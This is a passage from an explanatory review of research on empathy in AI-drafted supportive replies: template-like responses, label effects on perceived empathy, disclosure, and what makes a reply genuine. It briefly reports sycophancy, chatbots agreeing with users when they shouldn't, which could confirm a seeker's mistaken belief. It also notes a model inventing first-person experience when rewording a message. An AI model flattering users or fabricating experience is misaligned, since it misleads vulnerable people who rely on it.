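The second study is the better test of the template, because Gueorguieva and colleagues had built it on the first set of replies. A pattern fitted to one set of data usually does worse on another, and this one did worse on replies from GPT and Qwen. It still clearly separated the models' replies from people's.

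The coding in the second study, done by an AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) instead of people, was less reliable. When Gueorguieva and colleagues checked the model against the human coding from the first study, agreement averaged 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was low for reappraisal (0.45) and validation (0.59), but much higher for self-disclosure (0.83), questions (0.81) and offers of help (0.91). Many of the other moves are interchangeable in the template, so the low scores probably affect the totals less than they seem to.

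The two human groups differ almost as strikingly as humans and models do. Reddit commenters shared an experience of their own in 68% of replies, four times as often as the hired writers. This makes sense, since people often answer a stranger's post because they have been through something similar. But the 6% figure is then partly due to the template itself, which doesn't include sharing an experience, the thing Redditors do most. Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't try to find the pattern that best fitted the Reddit comments, so their result shows that people rarely follow the models' template, not that people have no template of their own.

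Neither group closely resembles Koko's supporters. The hired writers were trained and wrote as if they were a close friend. Gueorguieva and colleagues excluded only replies with obvious signs of AI use, so some of the remaining replies may have come from a chatbot. Removing these would probably have widened the gap. The Reddit comments had been selected for popularity and were at least 100 words long, while Koko's replies averaged two to three sentences, which leaves little room for alternating rounds of advice and reassurance.

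The paper's example draft is far from what a peer would write, and few volunteers would send it to a stranger unchanged. A person had posted about rage while playing a game, including harming themselves. GPT-4 Turbo expressed sorrow, paraphrased the post, called the passion understandable and then gave six numbered suggestions with bold headings, from time limits to professional help.

### Whether newer models still sound alike

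All six models are now old, and their successors may have moved away from the template. There were already signs of this between the two studies, as GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96% of its replies and GPT-4o in only 55%.

Kumar and colleagues had 968 people comfort an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. They then put four newer models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in the supporter's place, for 100 conversations each.

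To measure how alike the replies were, they converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and found the most similar message by another supporter in the same situation. They defined novelty as 1 minus that similarity, so a message with an exact match would score 0. The models' conversations averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, compared with about 0.44 for a random sample of human ones. The models scored well for empathy but used similar phrasing and tactics.

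The 10% of human conversations with the highest empathy scores were also more alike than the rest, with novelty between 0.35 and 0.38. Some similarity therefore seems to come with giving good support. If most people in distress want a supporter to acknowledge their feelings, good replies will have that in common. But even the highest-scoring human replies varied much more than the models'.

Neither this measure nor *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support conversations, shows whether the newer models follow Gueorguieva and colleagues' exact pattern. *HEART* does, however, also describe model replies as following "a consistent template". For the benchmark, 12 people and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the supporter's next message in 300 unfinished conversations. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people spread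 their replies more evenly over 15 strategies.

Readers who didn't know the source preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. The lead is modest, but the 16 models included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and results varied a lot by model. GPT-5 ranked well above the best human writer overall, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked below that writer. The human replies from the original dataset ranked last, so the size of the AI advantage depends heavily on which humans researchers choose.

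The ranking itself needs some caution. Some of HEART's developers work for Hippocratic AI, a company whose own model finished second.

### The wisdom of the crowd

Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, accepts that readers sometimes prefer AI's replies but objects to the conclusion that AI is better at empathy than humans. He compares the result to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight because the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

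A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people. Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues in APS Observer's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that its replies lose "the sharp edges of individual human responses". The experiments therefore compare one person's reply with a synthesis of many people's. When the AI's reply is rated higher, the person has been outdone by other people's combined efforts, which Thornton considers a more mundane and less dehumanising explanation than superhuman empathy.

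The analogy fits the finding that the moves fell in nearly the same order of frequency for models and the hired writers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. It would also explain why self-disclosure disappears, because thousands of people may all say "I'm so sorry", but each has a different story about last winter, and those stories can't be sensibly averaged.

Averaging explains less well why the replies are good. It worked for Galton because people's guesses of an animal's weight erred in both directions and the errors cancelled out. There is no reason to think that the errors in bad supportive replies do the same. TalkLife's supporters, for example, mostly expressed too little empathy, and an average of their replies would too. The models' profile of moves is much closer to that of people with psychology degrees than to that of Redditors, which suggests that selection plays a part as well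 as averaging. Developers also train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, as PeerPen's did with Reddit votes, so the replies perhaps reflect a selection of good answers more than an average of all answers.

Researchers could test this by asking an editor to combine 20 people's replies to the same post into one. If Thornton is right, readers should like the combined reply about as much as a model's. An easier test would use the replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues already have. If readers like AI's replies because of the template, then the 40% of human replies that fit it should score higher than the 60% that don't. Until someone shows this, the template is only a plausible explanation for the ratings, since the models' replies may also be more fluent or contain fewer blunders.

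Ovsyannikova and colleagues had in effect already replied to Thornton by arguing that empathy is an interaction between two parties, not just something that happens inside the giver. A recipient may therefore benefit even if the other party is artificial. On this view, it doesn't matter to the seeker whether the comfort came from one person or a synthesis of millions. Thornton answers with a second analogy, to placebos, which can make people feel better. He argues that even a clear benefit may not be enough to justify using one.

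His crowd analogy also points to a practical limitation of most studies, which compare one human reply with one AI reply. A post on Reddit can attract several people, who may between them offer a similar experience, a useful fact and a joke, so the seeker gets the crowd's separate replies rather than an average of them. One polished reply could be better than each of five uneven ones without being better than all five together.

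### One reply or many

Following a template doesn't make a single reply worse. Most condolence letters follow one, and the bereaved don't usually mind. A seeker who receives one AI-drafted message can't know that thousands of others follow the same template, and the ratings suggest that the template is a good one.

A single reply can still fail when the template doesn't suit the post. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that if replies have the same structure in every situation, they must fail to account for something about the situation. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when they shouldn't. Suppose someone writes that all their friends have secretly turned against them. Validation could be kind, or it could confirm a mistaken belief. The supporter may need to ask a question to find out which, and models rarely ask questions.

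HEART includes a test of this kind, with 20 conversations in which the seeker was angry, sceptical or resistant to help. People were more likely to point out the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations. The leading models' advantage over the average human disappeared, though the sample is too small for much confidence in this result.

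Repetition is a separate problem, and the rating studies could hardly have detected it. Gueorguieva and colleagues showed each reader four to eight replies, some by humans and some by models, all to different people's posts. They expect readers to notice the pattern only after several interactions, much as Rob Morris said he could pick out Koko's unedited drafts after a while. To find out whether seekers tire of the pattern, researchers would have to track the same people's ratings over weeks of replies.

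On a forum, noticing the template might not take weeks. If five volunteers answer the same post with help from the same model, the seeker could read five replies in a row that each paraphrase the post, call the feelings understandable and then give advice. Any of these replies might have scored well alone, but they would look odd together, and a seeker who recognised the pattern could suspect, even without a label, that a machine had helped.

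## What an AI label does to perceived empathy

People usually find a supportive reply less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it, even if the words are exactly the same. Most experiments on this label effect use replies with a single author, either a person or a machine. Fewer test the case of a seeker who reads an AI-drafted reply from a volunteer, but the best experiment on shared authorship suggests that the label "a human with AI" can lower perceived empathy as much as "an AI" does.

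### The same words under two names

Researchers have to vary both a reply's wording and its label to separate their effects. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply from either an AI chatbot or an untrained human, labeled as coming from an AI or a human. The label did not always match the real source, according to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*.

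People felt more heard when AI wrote the reply but less heard when the reply was labeled as AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that people felt equally heard and understood by either source. AI replies that people believed to be human made them feel more heard than replies humans had written. An AI draft that a volunteer sends without disclosing it would presumably have the same advantage.

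In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) used only AI-written replies, so only the label differed. Their nine studies had 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some were told that an AI was writing it, and others that another participant was. Those who thought a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic (d = 0.34). With an effect of that size, someone who believes a person wrote the reply will rate it higher than someone who believes an AI did about 60% of the time.

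The result held for different models, reply lengths and delays. People also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after a reply that supposedly came from a human. This makes it harder to argue that a label changes only people's considered opinion of whether a machine can understand them. These differences are modest but consistent, whereas the literal media equation predicts little or no difference between identical replies.

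In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project, Zhao (2025) repeated the first study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people she kept in the analysis, the label effect was 0.47. Her sample sizes imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.72, which includes the original figure, so this isn't good evidence that the penalty has grown.

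In Zhao's study, with outliers excluded, replies labelled as human averaged 9.2 out of 10 for empathy, and those labelled as AI averaged 8.5. People still found the replies very empathic when they thought a machine had written them.

How much an AI label lowers a reply's perceived empathy seems to depend on the kind of empathy the reply offers. Researchers often distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels), emotional or affective empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring and wanting to help). Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Zhao's results were similar, with a smaller and non-significant difference for cognitive empathy.

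This makes sense, since a machine can show that it has followed a story more convincingly than it can claim to be sad about it. It also suggests that AI help is easier to disclose for some parts of a reply than others. A label may only slightly reduce the empathy people perceive in a paraphrase of the seeker's problem, but it may do much more damage to "my heart aches for you."

### When the wording matters more

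Other evidence suggests that the label matters less than the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) showed people advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and humans wrote the other half, and the researchers varied the stated author independently of the real one. Each participant rated five texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

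In the first experiment, which had 641 people in its final sample, AI-written advice scored higher for overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, whatever the label said. The label had no statistically significant effect on anything. These are the averages for the AI-written advice:

| Rating | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall quality | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
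| Cognitive empathy | 4.18 | 4.11 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.13 |

All four averages are lower with the AI label than with the human one, for both the AI-written and the human-written advice. For the AI-written texts, three of the four differences are a bit over 0.2 standard deviations. That is smaller than Rubin and colleagues' effect, but Festor and colleagues used a strict significance threshold of 0.01. Their experiment supports a small label effect better than no effect.

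In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page next to a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label now lowered overall quality by 0.31 points and emotional empathy by 0.33. Wording still affected quality more than the label did, with AI-written advice scoring 0.59 points higher. But wording made no significant difference to emotional empathy, which the researchers measured by asking whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations.

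So Festor and colleagues are right that wording outweighs the label for most of what they measured, but seekers may value shared experience most in a peer. Their design also probably reduced the label's effect. They chose the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers had found most human-sounding, and GPT-4 had been instructed to sound human. Their participants judged advice to somebody else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants read replies to their own experiences.

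Many people don't even take in a label. In the first experiment, 288 of the 930 people who remained after one early exclusion could not correctly recall what they had been told about the task, although they saw three reminders. The researchers left them out of the analysis. In the second experiment, 103 of 616 people failed a similar check despite the pictures.

On a real platform, people who missed or forgot the label would still be reading replies. If around a sixth to a third of paid participants miss or forget a prominent label, many seekers could miss a one-line notice like Koko's. The notice's average effect would then look small even if those who read it objected to AI.

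### Setting the penalty against the advantage

In *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, Ong and colleagues describe two "dueling effects" in which AI's wording raises ratings and knowing that AI was involved lowers them. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies the review, treats these as separate questions rather than subtracting one effect from the other. It estimates the wording advantage at 0.54 standard deviations, the figure mentioned earlier.

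If human replies average 3.50 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, an unlabelled AI reply would average 4.04. If the label lowers the score by 0.34, as in Rubin and colleagues' first study, the labelled AI reply averages 3.70, still 0.20 above the human one. With Zhao's estimate of 0.47, it averages 3.57, only 0.07 above. At the upper end of her confidence interval, it scores below the human reply.

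This arithmetic shows that the two effects are of similar size, but it doesn't establish which is larger in peer support. One problem is that the effects are measured in different units. When outside readers judge many different replies, the standard deviation includes differences between the replies as well as between the readers. The standard deviation among people rating a reply to their own story measures something else, so 0.34 of one can't be directly subtracted from 0.54 of the other.

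The sum also assumes that the label lowers every reply's perceived empathy by the same amount. Rubin and colleagues measured the penalty only on AI-written text, and it might be larger or smaller for a weaker reply. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind, but their experiments could easily have missed a small one.

The quality of the reply the volunteer would have written without AI matters even more. A volunteer who writes well might gain nothing from a draft and still seem less empathetic because of the AI label, while one who would have written a platitude like "tomorrow is a fresh start" has much more to gain.

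Experiments that compare honestly labelled replies avoid the subtraction. Yin and colleagues found that AI and human replies tied, and in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiment AI still led, but by less, when readers saw the labels. A study of therapy transcripts looks worse for AI. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine*, reports that people tended to rate a transcript higher for empathy and professionalism when they thought a human had written it. Length could explain part of the difference between these results, since a therapy conversation involves much more of a relationship than a single reply.

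### What people choose

Ratings also don't fully show what people want. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose the source of each reply and told them truthfully what it was. In the first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". Student research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o had written the AI replies.

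People chose human replies over AI replies 57% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them. A second study with 196 students gave nearly the same result.

For the third study, Wenger and colleagues used the replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected, including those by crisis volunteers. The AI's lead in empathy fell from 0.83 points in the second study to 0.18, and people now chose the human deck 62% of the time. Better human replies removed most of the AI's advantage even though the labels had not changed. But half of the situations were now happy ones, so the quality of the replies may not explain the whole difference.

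A preference of 57% is mild, and in the first study a quarter of the participants chose AI more often than not. The ratings also come only from replies that people had chosen to receive, and someone who picks the AI deck may already be inclined to like its replies. This makes the comparison less clean than Yin and colleagues' random assignment.

In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether they would like an empathetic reply to each from a human or an AI. They received replies to two of the situations by the next day. This was closer to real support because the participants' choices decided who would answer them. Wenger and colleagues conclude from all their studies that people prefer human empathy even though they rate AI empathy more highly.

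Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply. As we've seen, a young person on a forum may wait 22 days for a first answer, so the choice is realistic.

This affects how to interpret the high ratings for unlabelled drafts. Someone who posts on a peer support forum could have got an answer from a chatbot in seconds, so by posting they have arguably chosen the "HUMAN" deck. If a volunteer sends an AI draft without mentioning it, the seeker may like the reply better than what the volunteer would have written, but it isn't quite what they chose. Wenger and colleagues didn't offer a third deck of replies written by a person with AI, so we don't know how many people would have picked it.

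### When a person and a machine share the work

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found no smaller penalty for advice believed to come from a human working with AI than for advice believed to come from AI alone. This is a close, though not exact, test of the natural guess that readers discount a reply in proportion to how much of it AI wrote. If that guess were right and a fully AI-written reply lost a third of a standard deviation, a reply that a volunteer wrote with AI's help should lose less.

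In the first study, 1,050 participants read four short exchanges between a patient and an online medical service, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. A third of the participants were told that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had worked together.

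| Comparison | Loss of perceived empathy (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI instead of human | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Human + AI instead of human | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.41 |

With 350 people in each group, the difference between the two AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations. Shared authorship could therefore be somewhat better or worse than AI alone, but the data don't support the idea that it halves the penalty. Perceived reliability fell by similar amounts. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand didn't change, so people weren't simply rating everything lower.

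The second study found the same pattern in 1,230 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. They were also less willing to follow advice when they thought AI had been involved. When offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 22.9% of the "human + AI" group saved it, compared with 19.3% of the physician group and 18.5% of the AI group. These differences weren't significant, so people who rated the "human + AI" advice lower were apparently no less interested in the service.

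The result might not carry over to peer support, partly because of how the second study described its chatbot. It was presented as AI-supported, with answers that a doctor had "revised and supplemented". This makes the human an editor of the machine's work, as with an AI draft. A label saying that AI had revised a person's writing might do less harm.

Patients also want different things from a doctor and a peer. A doctor who uses AI may raise worries about competence, which matter less with a peer because people rarely go to a peer for expertise. But a peer's reply offers little besides understanding and experience, so doubt about who is behind it could be more damaging. The participants were also not patients asking their own questions, and an answer about acid reflux has few opportunities to make a reader feel cared for.

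Rubin and colleagues studied a setting closer to peer support, but their evidence is only correlational. They asked people who had received a supposedly human reply how much they thought AI had helped to write it. The more help people suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply, even though nobody had suggested to them that AI was involved.

Suspicion was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the low ratings. A person who finds a reply hollow may conclude that a machine was involved, and someone who is generally distrustful might both suspect AI and give low ratings. Rubin and colleagues' study of personal distress can't rule out these explanations. Reis and colleagues' experiment can, but it concerns medical advice. The two studies' results point in the same direction, which makes each more convincing.

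Zhao reports that she did not replicate the suspicion result, but her data are more favourable to it than that implies. She tested whether suspecting help from the other source lowered ratings more for supposedly human replies than for supposedly AI ones, and found no significant difference. For peer support, the relevant question is whether suspicion lowered ratings among those who thought a human had replied.

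Her regression output implies that it did. In this group, ratings fell by about 0.31 points out of 10 for each standard deviation of suspicion, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.60. An increase of two standard deviations in suspicion therefore went with about the same drop as being told the reply came from an AI. The interval only just excludes zero and the analysis was exploratory, so this mildly supports Rubin and colleagues' finding, and it gives no reason to think the effect has gone away.

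Zhao suggests that people may have come to accept AI help as long as the reply still comes from another person. Some people clearly have. In interviews with people who ask AI for advice on communicating with others, conducted for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants regarded another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One was almost moved to tears when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few felt the opposite, including one who called it "a perfunctory act".

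Everyone in those interviews had used AI in this way, so they are likely to be more tolerant than most seekers. The kind of help also matters. The mother and a supporter who sends a stranger a draft made in three seconds could both truthfully say that AI had helped, but the mother used its advice in addition to her own effort to understand her daughter better, while the supporter is using it to save effort.

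### Whether the problem is AI or help

If people dislike learning that someone else shaped a message, they should also react badly when the helper is human. A 2023 experiment led by Bingjie Liu of Ohio State University compared human help with AI help. The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships* reports that 208 people wrote to a fictional friend called Taylor about a situation such as burnout or a conflict with a colleague. They then received Taylor's reply and learned whether Taylor had help writing it.

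Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that people who learned that a friend, Taylor, had used AI to help write a message were less satisfied with the friendship and less certain where they stood with Taylor. They also thought Taylor had made less effort. But SciTechDaily reports that help from another person had negative effects as well. At least part of the apparent penalty for using AI may therefore be a penalty for getting any help with the message.

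We would expect this from the example of the secretary's condolence letter, but if people treat human and machine helpers equally, the two penalties should be about the same size.

Friendship probably makes the reaction stronger. Taylor was supposed to be a friend who knew the reader well, and friends expect each other to find their own words. A Koko seeker has no existing relationship with the supporter and may never hear from them again. The seeker might be disappointed in the reply but has little reason to wonder how the supporter feels about them.

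*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that readers also treat AI-assisted messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In one experiment, the researchers put the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" on messages from someone called John. They predicted that the label would make John seem less warm when he was thanking someone or apologising, but not when he was bragging or blaming someone else.

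On this account, a kind message normally reflects well on its sender, but less so if a machine may have supplied the kindness. A boastful message earns its sender little credit to begin with, so an AI label has less effect on it. Supportive replies are kind messages, like thanks and apologies, so they would be among those a label hurts most.

Some PeerPen users who found its suggestions helpful still worried about how seekers would take a reply if they knew about the AI, and whether the supporter had really engaged with the seeker. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate how a reply is produced as well as the quality of its text. Neither they nor Koko randomly assigned seekers in distress to see different descriptions of the same AI-assisted reply, the experiment that would settle how an AI label affects perceived empathy.

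Those descriptions would need careful wording. Reis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a combination of human and AI much more after being assured that humans would make the final decision. "A volunteer read your message and chose these words with help from an AI" might therefore be received better than "human + AI", but it would be false on a platform where supporters send AI drafts after only a few seconds.

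If the penalty is the same for any amount of AI help, volunteers who use AI lightly end up worst off. Suppose a full draft improves a volunteer's reply by 0.54 standard deviations, a few suggested edits improve it by 0.10, and labeling either reply lowers its score by 0.26. Leaving aside the problems with combining such figures, the fully drafted reply has a net gain of 0.28 and the lightly edited one a net loss of 0.16. A platform that used the same label for any amount of AI help would give conscientious volunteers a reason to accept whole drafts, or to not disclose the help they had.

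### Help that nobody mentions

If a volunteer doesn't disclose that AI drafted a message, the recipient probably won't be able to tell, at least from that message alone. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked people to judge whether a human or an AI had written personal profiles of the kind found on dating, job and home-rental sites. Participants did little better than chance. Many relied on plausible but misleading signs of a human author, such as first-person pronouns or mentions of family.

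Festor and colleagues reused texts that earlier readers had scored from 1, "definitely AI-generated", to 5, "definitely human-written". The 50 most human-sounding texts by GPT-4 averaged 4.40, while the human texts averaged 4.87. Those 50 were selected from a large set, but a supporter choosing among drafts could also pick the most natural ones.

The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Most People Do Not Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was* (2026) reports research in which most people never questioned whether AI had written a personal message. Readers appear to assume that a person wrote unlabelled texts, which would explain why Festor and colleagues' unlabelled texts scored almost as well as those labelled human.

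Undisclosed AI help can improve how people see the sender, unless they suspect it. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had pairs of people chat by text, some with smart replies. When people used the suggestions, they wrote faster and more positively, and their partners thought better of them. But people thought worse of partners they suspected of using smart replies.

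As in Rubin and colleagues' study, people formed the suspicion themselves, and a cold or awkward partner may simply have seemed more robotic. If suspicion did cause the low opinions, it would often harm someone who hadn't used AI, because people are poor at telling who has. A volunteer who writes every word but tends to paraphrase, validate and then advise could lose a seeker's trust, while one who sends a well-chosen AI draft could keep it.

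People may also get better at detecting AI text with practice. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study judged texts by strangers and had no chance to get used to one tool's style, but regular users of a support forum might. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow."

Seekers may be better off learning about the AI before they read a reply than afterwards. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of empathy, the empathy people feel for the narrator of a personal story. Participants wrote a story of their own and then read one by a human and one by ChatGPT. Telling them beforehand which was which lowered their empathy for the ChatGPT narrator (d = 0.27 or 0.40, depending on how the researchers had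 produced the story).

All participants also rated how their empathy would change if AI had written the stories they read, from 1 ("a lot less") to 4 ("a lot more"). Those who had known about the AI from the start averaged about 2.2, compared with about 1.9 for those who hadn't. So people expected AI authorship to matter less once they had knowingly read an AI's story. The evidence is indirect, because the second group had to imagine learning that AI wrote the stories, and people can overestimate how much such news would bother them.

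The same study suggests particular caution with first-person stories. Nobody had lived through what the ChatGPT narrator described, and when a model drafts "I went through this last winter" for a volunteer, that experience may be invented too. A seeker who learned that the story was invented would have a better reason to feel deceived than one who learned that AI had rephrased some advice.

The law mostly lets platforms and volunteers decide whether to tell seekers that AI helped write a reply. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Kokobot would have to identify itself as a bot, but a seeker still wouldn't know who wrote a supporter's reply. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, unless the tool only assists with standard editing,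 but a seeker wouldn't see the mark. The article requires visible disclosure only for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI, but doesn't cover messages that people send. Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy the same year but exempted peer support.

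## What makes a supportive reply genuine

A seeker who sees an AI label learns that a machine helped write the reply, but not whether the volunteer cared about her, read her post closely or would have said much the same thing alone. Someone who asks whether a reply is genuine may want to know any of these things, and AI help doesn't affect them all in the same way.

### Four meanings of "genuine"

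The word "empathy" causes similar trouble. The psychologist Mark Davis and his colleagues, whose work APS Observer describes, warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. "Genuine" can mean at least four things about a supportive reply:

- Sincerity: the supporter means what the reply says.
- Effort: the supporter gave the seeker attention and took some trouble over the reply.
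- Experience: the reply draws on something the supporter has lived through.
- Choice: the supporter decided what the reply would say.

A reply is sincere if its words match what the supporter thinks and feels, whoever came up with them. "I'm so sorry" is sincere if the supporter is sorry, although millions of people have written it before. The supporter's own experience matters mostly when the reply claims it. Someone who has never lost a job can still write "that sounds exhausting" to someone who has. Choosing a message mostly means choosing its content, so a supporter who decides to tell a seeker that an argument wasn't her fault has chosen the message, even if someone else helps word it.

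### Five hard cases

In each of these cases, some or all of the wording comes from somewhere other than the sender:

| Case | Sincerity | Effort | Experience | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting card | Usually | A little | No | Picked from a rack |
| Crisis volunteer's trained script | Usually | Yes, if they listen | Rarely | In part |
| AI draft sent unread | No | No | No | No |
| AI draft chosen after long thought | Yes | Yes | Only if the supporter has it | Yes |
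| Non-fluent speaker's own message, reworded by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the original had it | Yes |

Few people would call a greeting card insincere because a stranger wrote the verse. When Rob Morris compared Koko's drafts to e-cards, he was complaining about the lack of effort. A card also deceives nobody, because everyone knows that the sender didn't write the verse, but forum readers usually assume that the supporter wrote the reply.

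Crisis volunteers learn to paraphrase and validate, and APS Observer notes that AI replies resemble what counselling programmes and active-listening workshops teach. So following a template can't by itself make a reply fake. A volunteer still has to listen before paraphrasing, and has to decide when the caller needs advice or silence. If AI drafts the paraphrase, the supporter might skip the listening. Too much procedure can also make people sound mechanical, even without AI. University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* argues that AI's advantage is unsurprising because protocols have forced doctors to "play the bot game".

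A supporter who sends a draft unread can't mean what it says, even if she wishes every seeker well. One participant in the PeerPen study worried about a draft that mistakenly said "I'm really glad to hear that" to someone in distress. If the draft is good, though, the seeker may feel well understood, so a reply can seem empathic without being at all genuine.

Suppose the supporter reads the post three times, rejects four drafts and sends the fifth because it expresses what she had been trying to say. She has probably put in more effort than whoever told a TalkLife seeker that tomorrow is a fresh start. She may have convinced herself that the draft says what she meant, since fluent writing can easily give that impression. But people also recognise their own thoughts in songs and poems, and we don't usually say they are mistaken. Still, her reply could be word for word the same as one sent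 unread, and the seeker has no way to tell them apart.

The view that AI wording alone makes a reply fake is hardest to defend when a non-fluent speaker uses AI only to improve her English. The thought, the concern and perhaps the experience are still hers. However, she may be unable to check the result. If she writes "I was also sad long time" and a model changes it to "I battled depression for years", she has told the seeker something that may be untrue.

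### What AI empathy may lack

The debate over AI empathy mainly concerns chatbots that comfort people directly, but its arguments are about the same four things. *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) gives two reasons why people stop valuing an empathic reply once they learn that AI produced it. The first is that they can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so giving it shows that the recipient matters, whereas AI gives no one time or emotion. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) quotes and disputes both reasons.

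*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon, Perry and colleagues, 2024) develops the second reason. People find empathy tiring, often avoid it and tend to save it for those close to them. A person who offers it has therefore singled someone out, whereas a chatbot would respond with the same enthusiasm to anybody. The paper adds that people call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to, so even a brief exchange may depend on a person being there.

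Tagesson and Stenseke object that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it. That is true, but it helps their case less than it seems to, because the parent really does care. They also argue that attitudes can change, citing an experiment in which people found an AI more empathetic after researchers led them to believe it had a caring motive. That result arguably supports Perry, since it suggests that people want the motive as well as the words.

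Their objection to the argument that effort makes empathy genuine relies on another experiment, in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug someone from another social group. The people they hugged probably wouldn't have thought the hug less genuine if they had found out why. But someone who thinks empathy is unlimited still has to stop and hug one person instead of walking past. Their better suggestion is an AI tuned to one person, which would put that person ahead of everyone else. This would answer the complaint that AI responds to everybody alike, although the person might value it less on learning that every other customer had one too.

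Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make a stronger claim about medical care, that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". Their argument for impossibility goes roughly like this:

1. To empathise with a patient is to imagine, guided by one's own emotions, how a particular moment feels to that patient.
2. This takes attention, which the carer directs at the patient out of a wish to help.
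3. An AI has no such wish, so if it picks out what matters to the patient, it does so only by accident.
4. An AI therefore can't empathise, however good its replies are.

In their view, someone can empathise without any special inner sensation, as long as they follow the other person's changing emotions closely. Their argument therefore doesn't rely on the claim that AI has no conscious feelings. It also means that a volunteer who reads carefully without feeling sorrow could still count as empathising.

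"By accident" seems too strong. Developers train models on people's judgements of which replies are good, so a well-aimed paraphrase is no more accidental than a well-aimed sentence in a self-help book. Montemayor and colleagues could answer that the developers wanted to help people in general and nobody was attending to this patient. That objection holds for a chatbot and for a draft sent unread, but not for a draft that a volunteer has compared with the post and chosen for this seeker.

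Montemayor and colleagues base their moral argument on the benefits of empathy in medicine. Patients reveal more, follow treatment better and cope better with bad news when they sense that a clinician is emotionally with them. A convincing imitation might bring some of the same benefits, but only by deceiving the patient. Even if patients know the source, Montemayor and colleagues think calling the imitation empathy would lower people's expectations of human care, particularly in health systems short of money. They would accept an openly artificial tool that gives people feedback on their emotions, provided nobody calls it empathy.

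### The case for AI empathy

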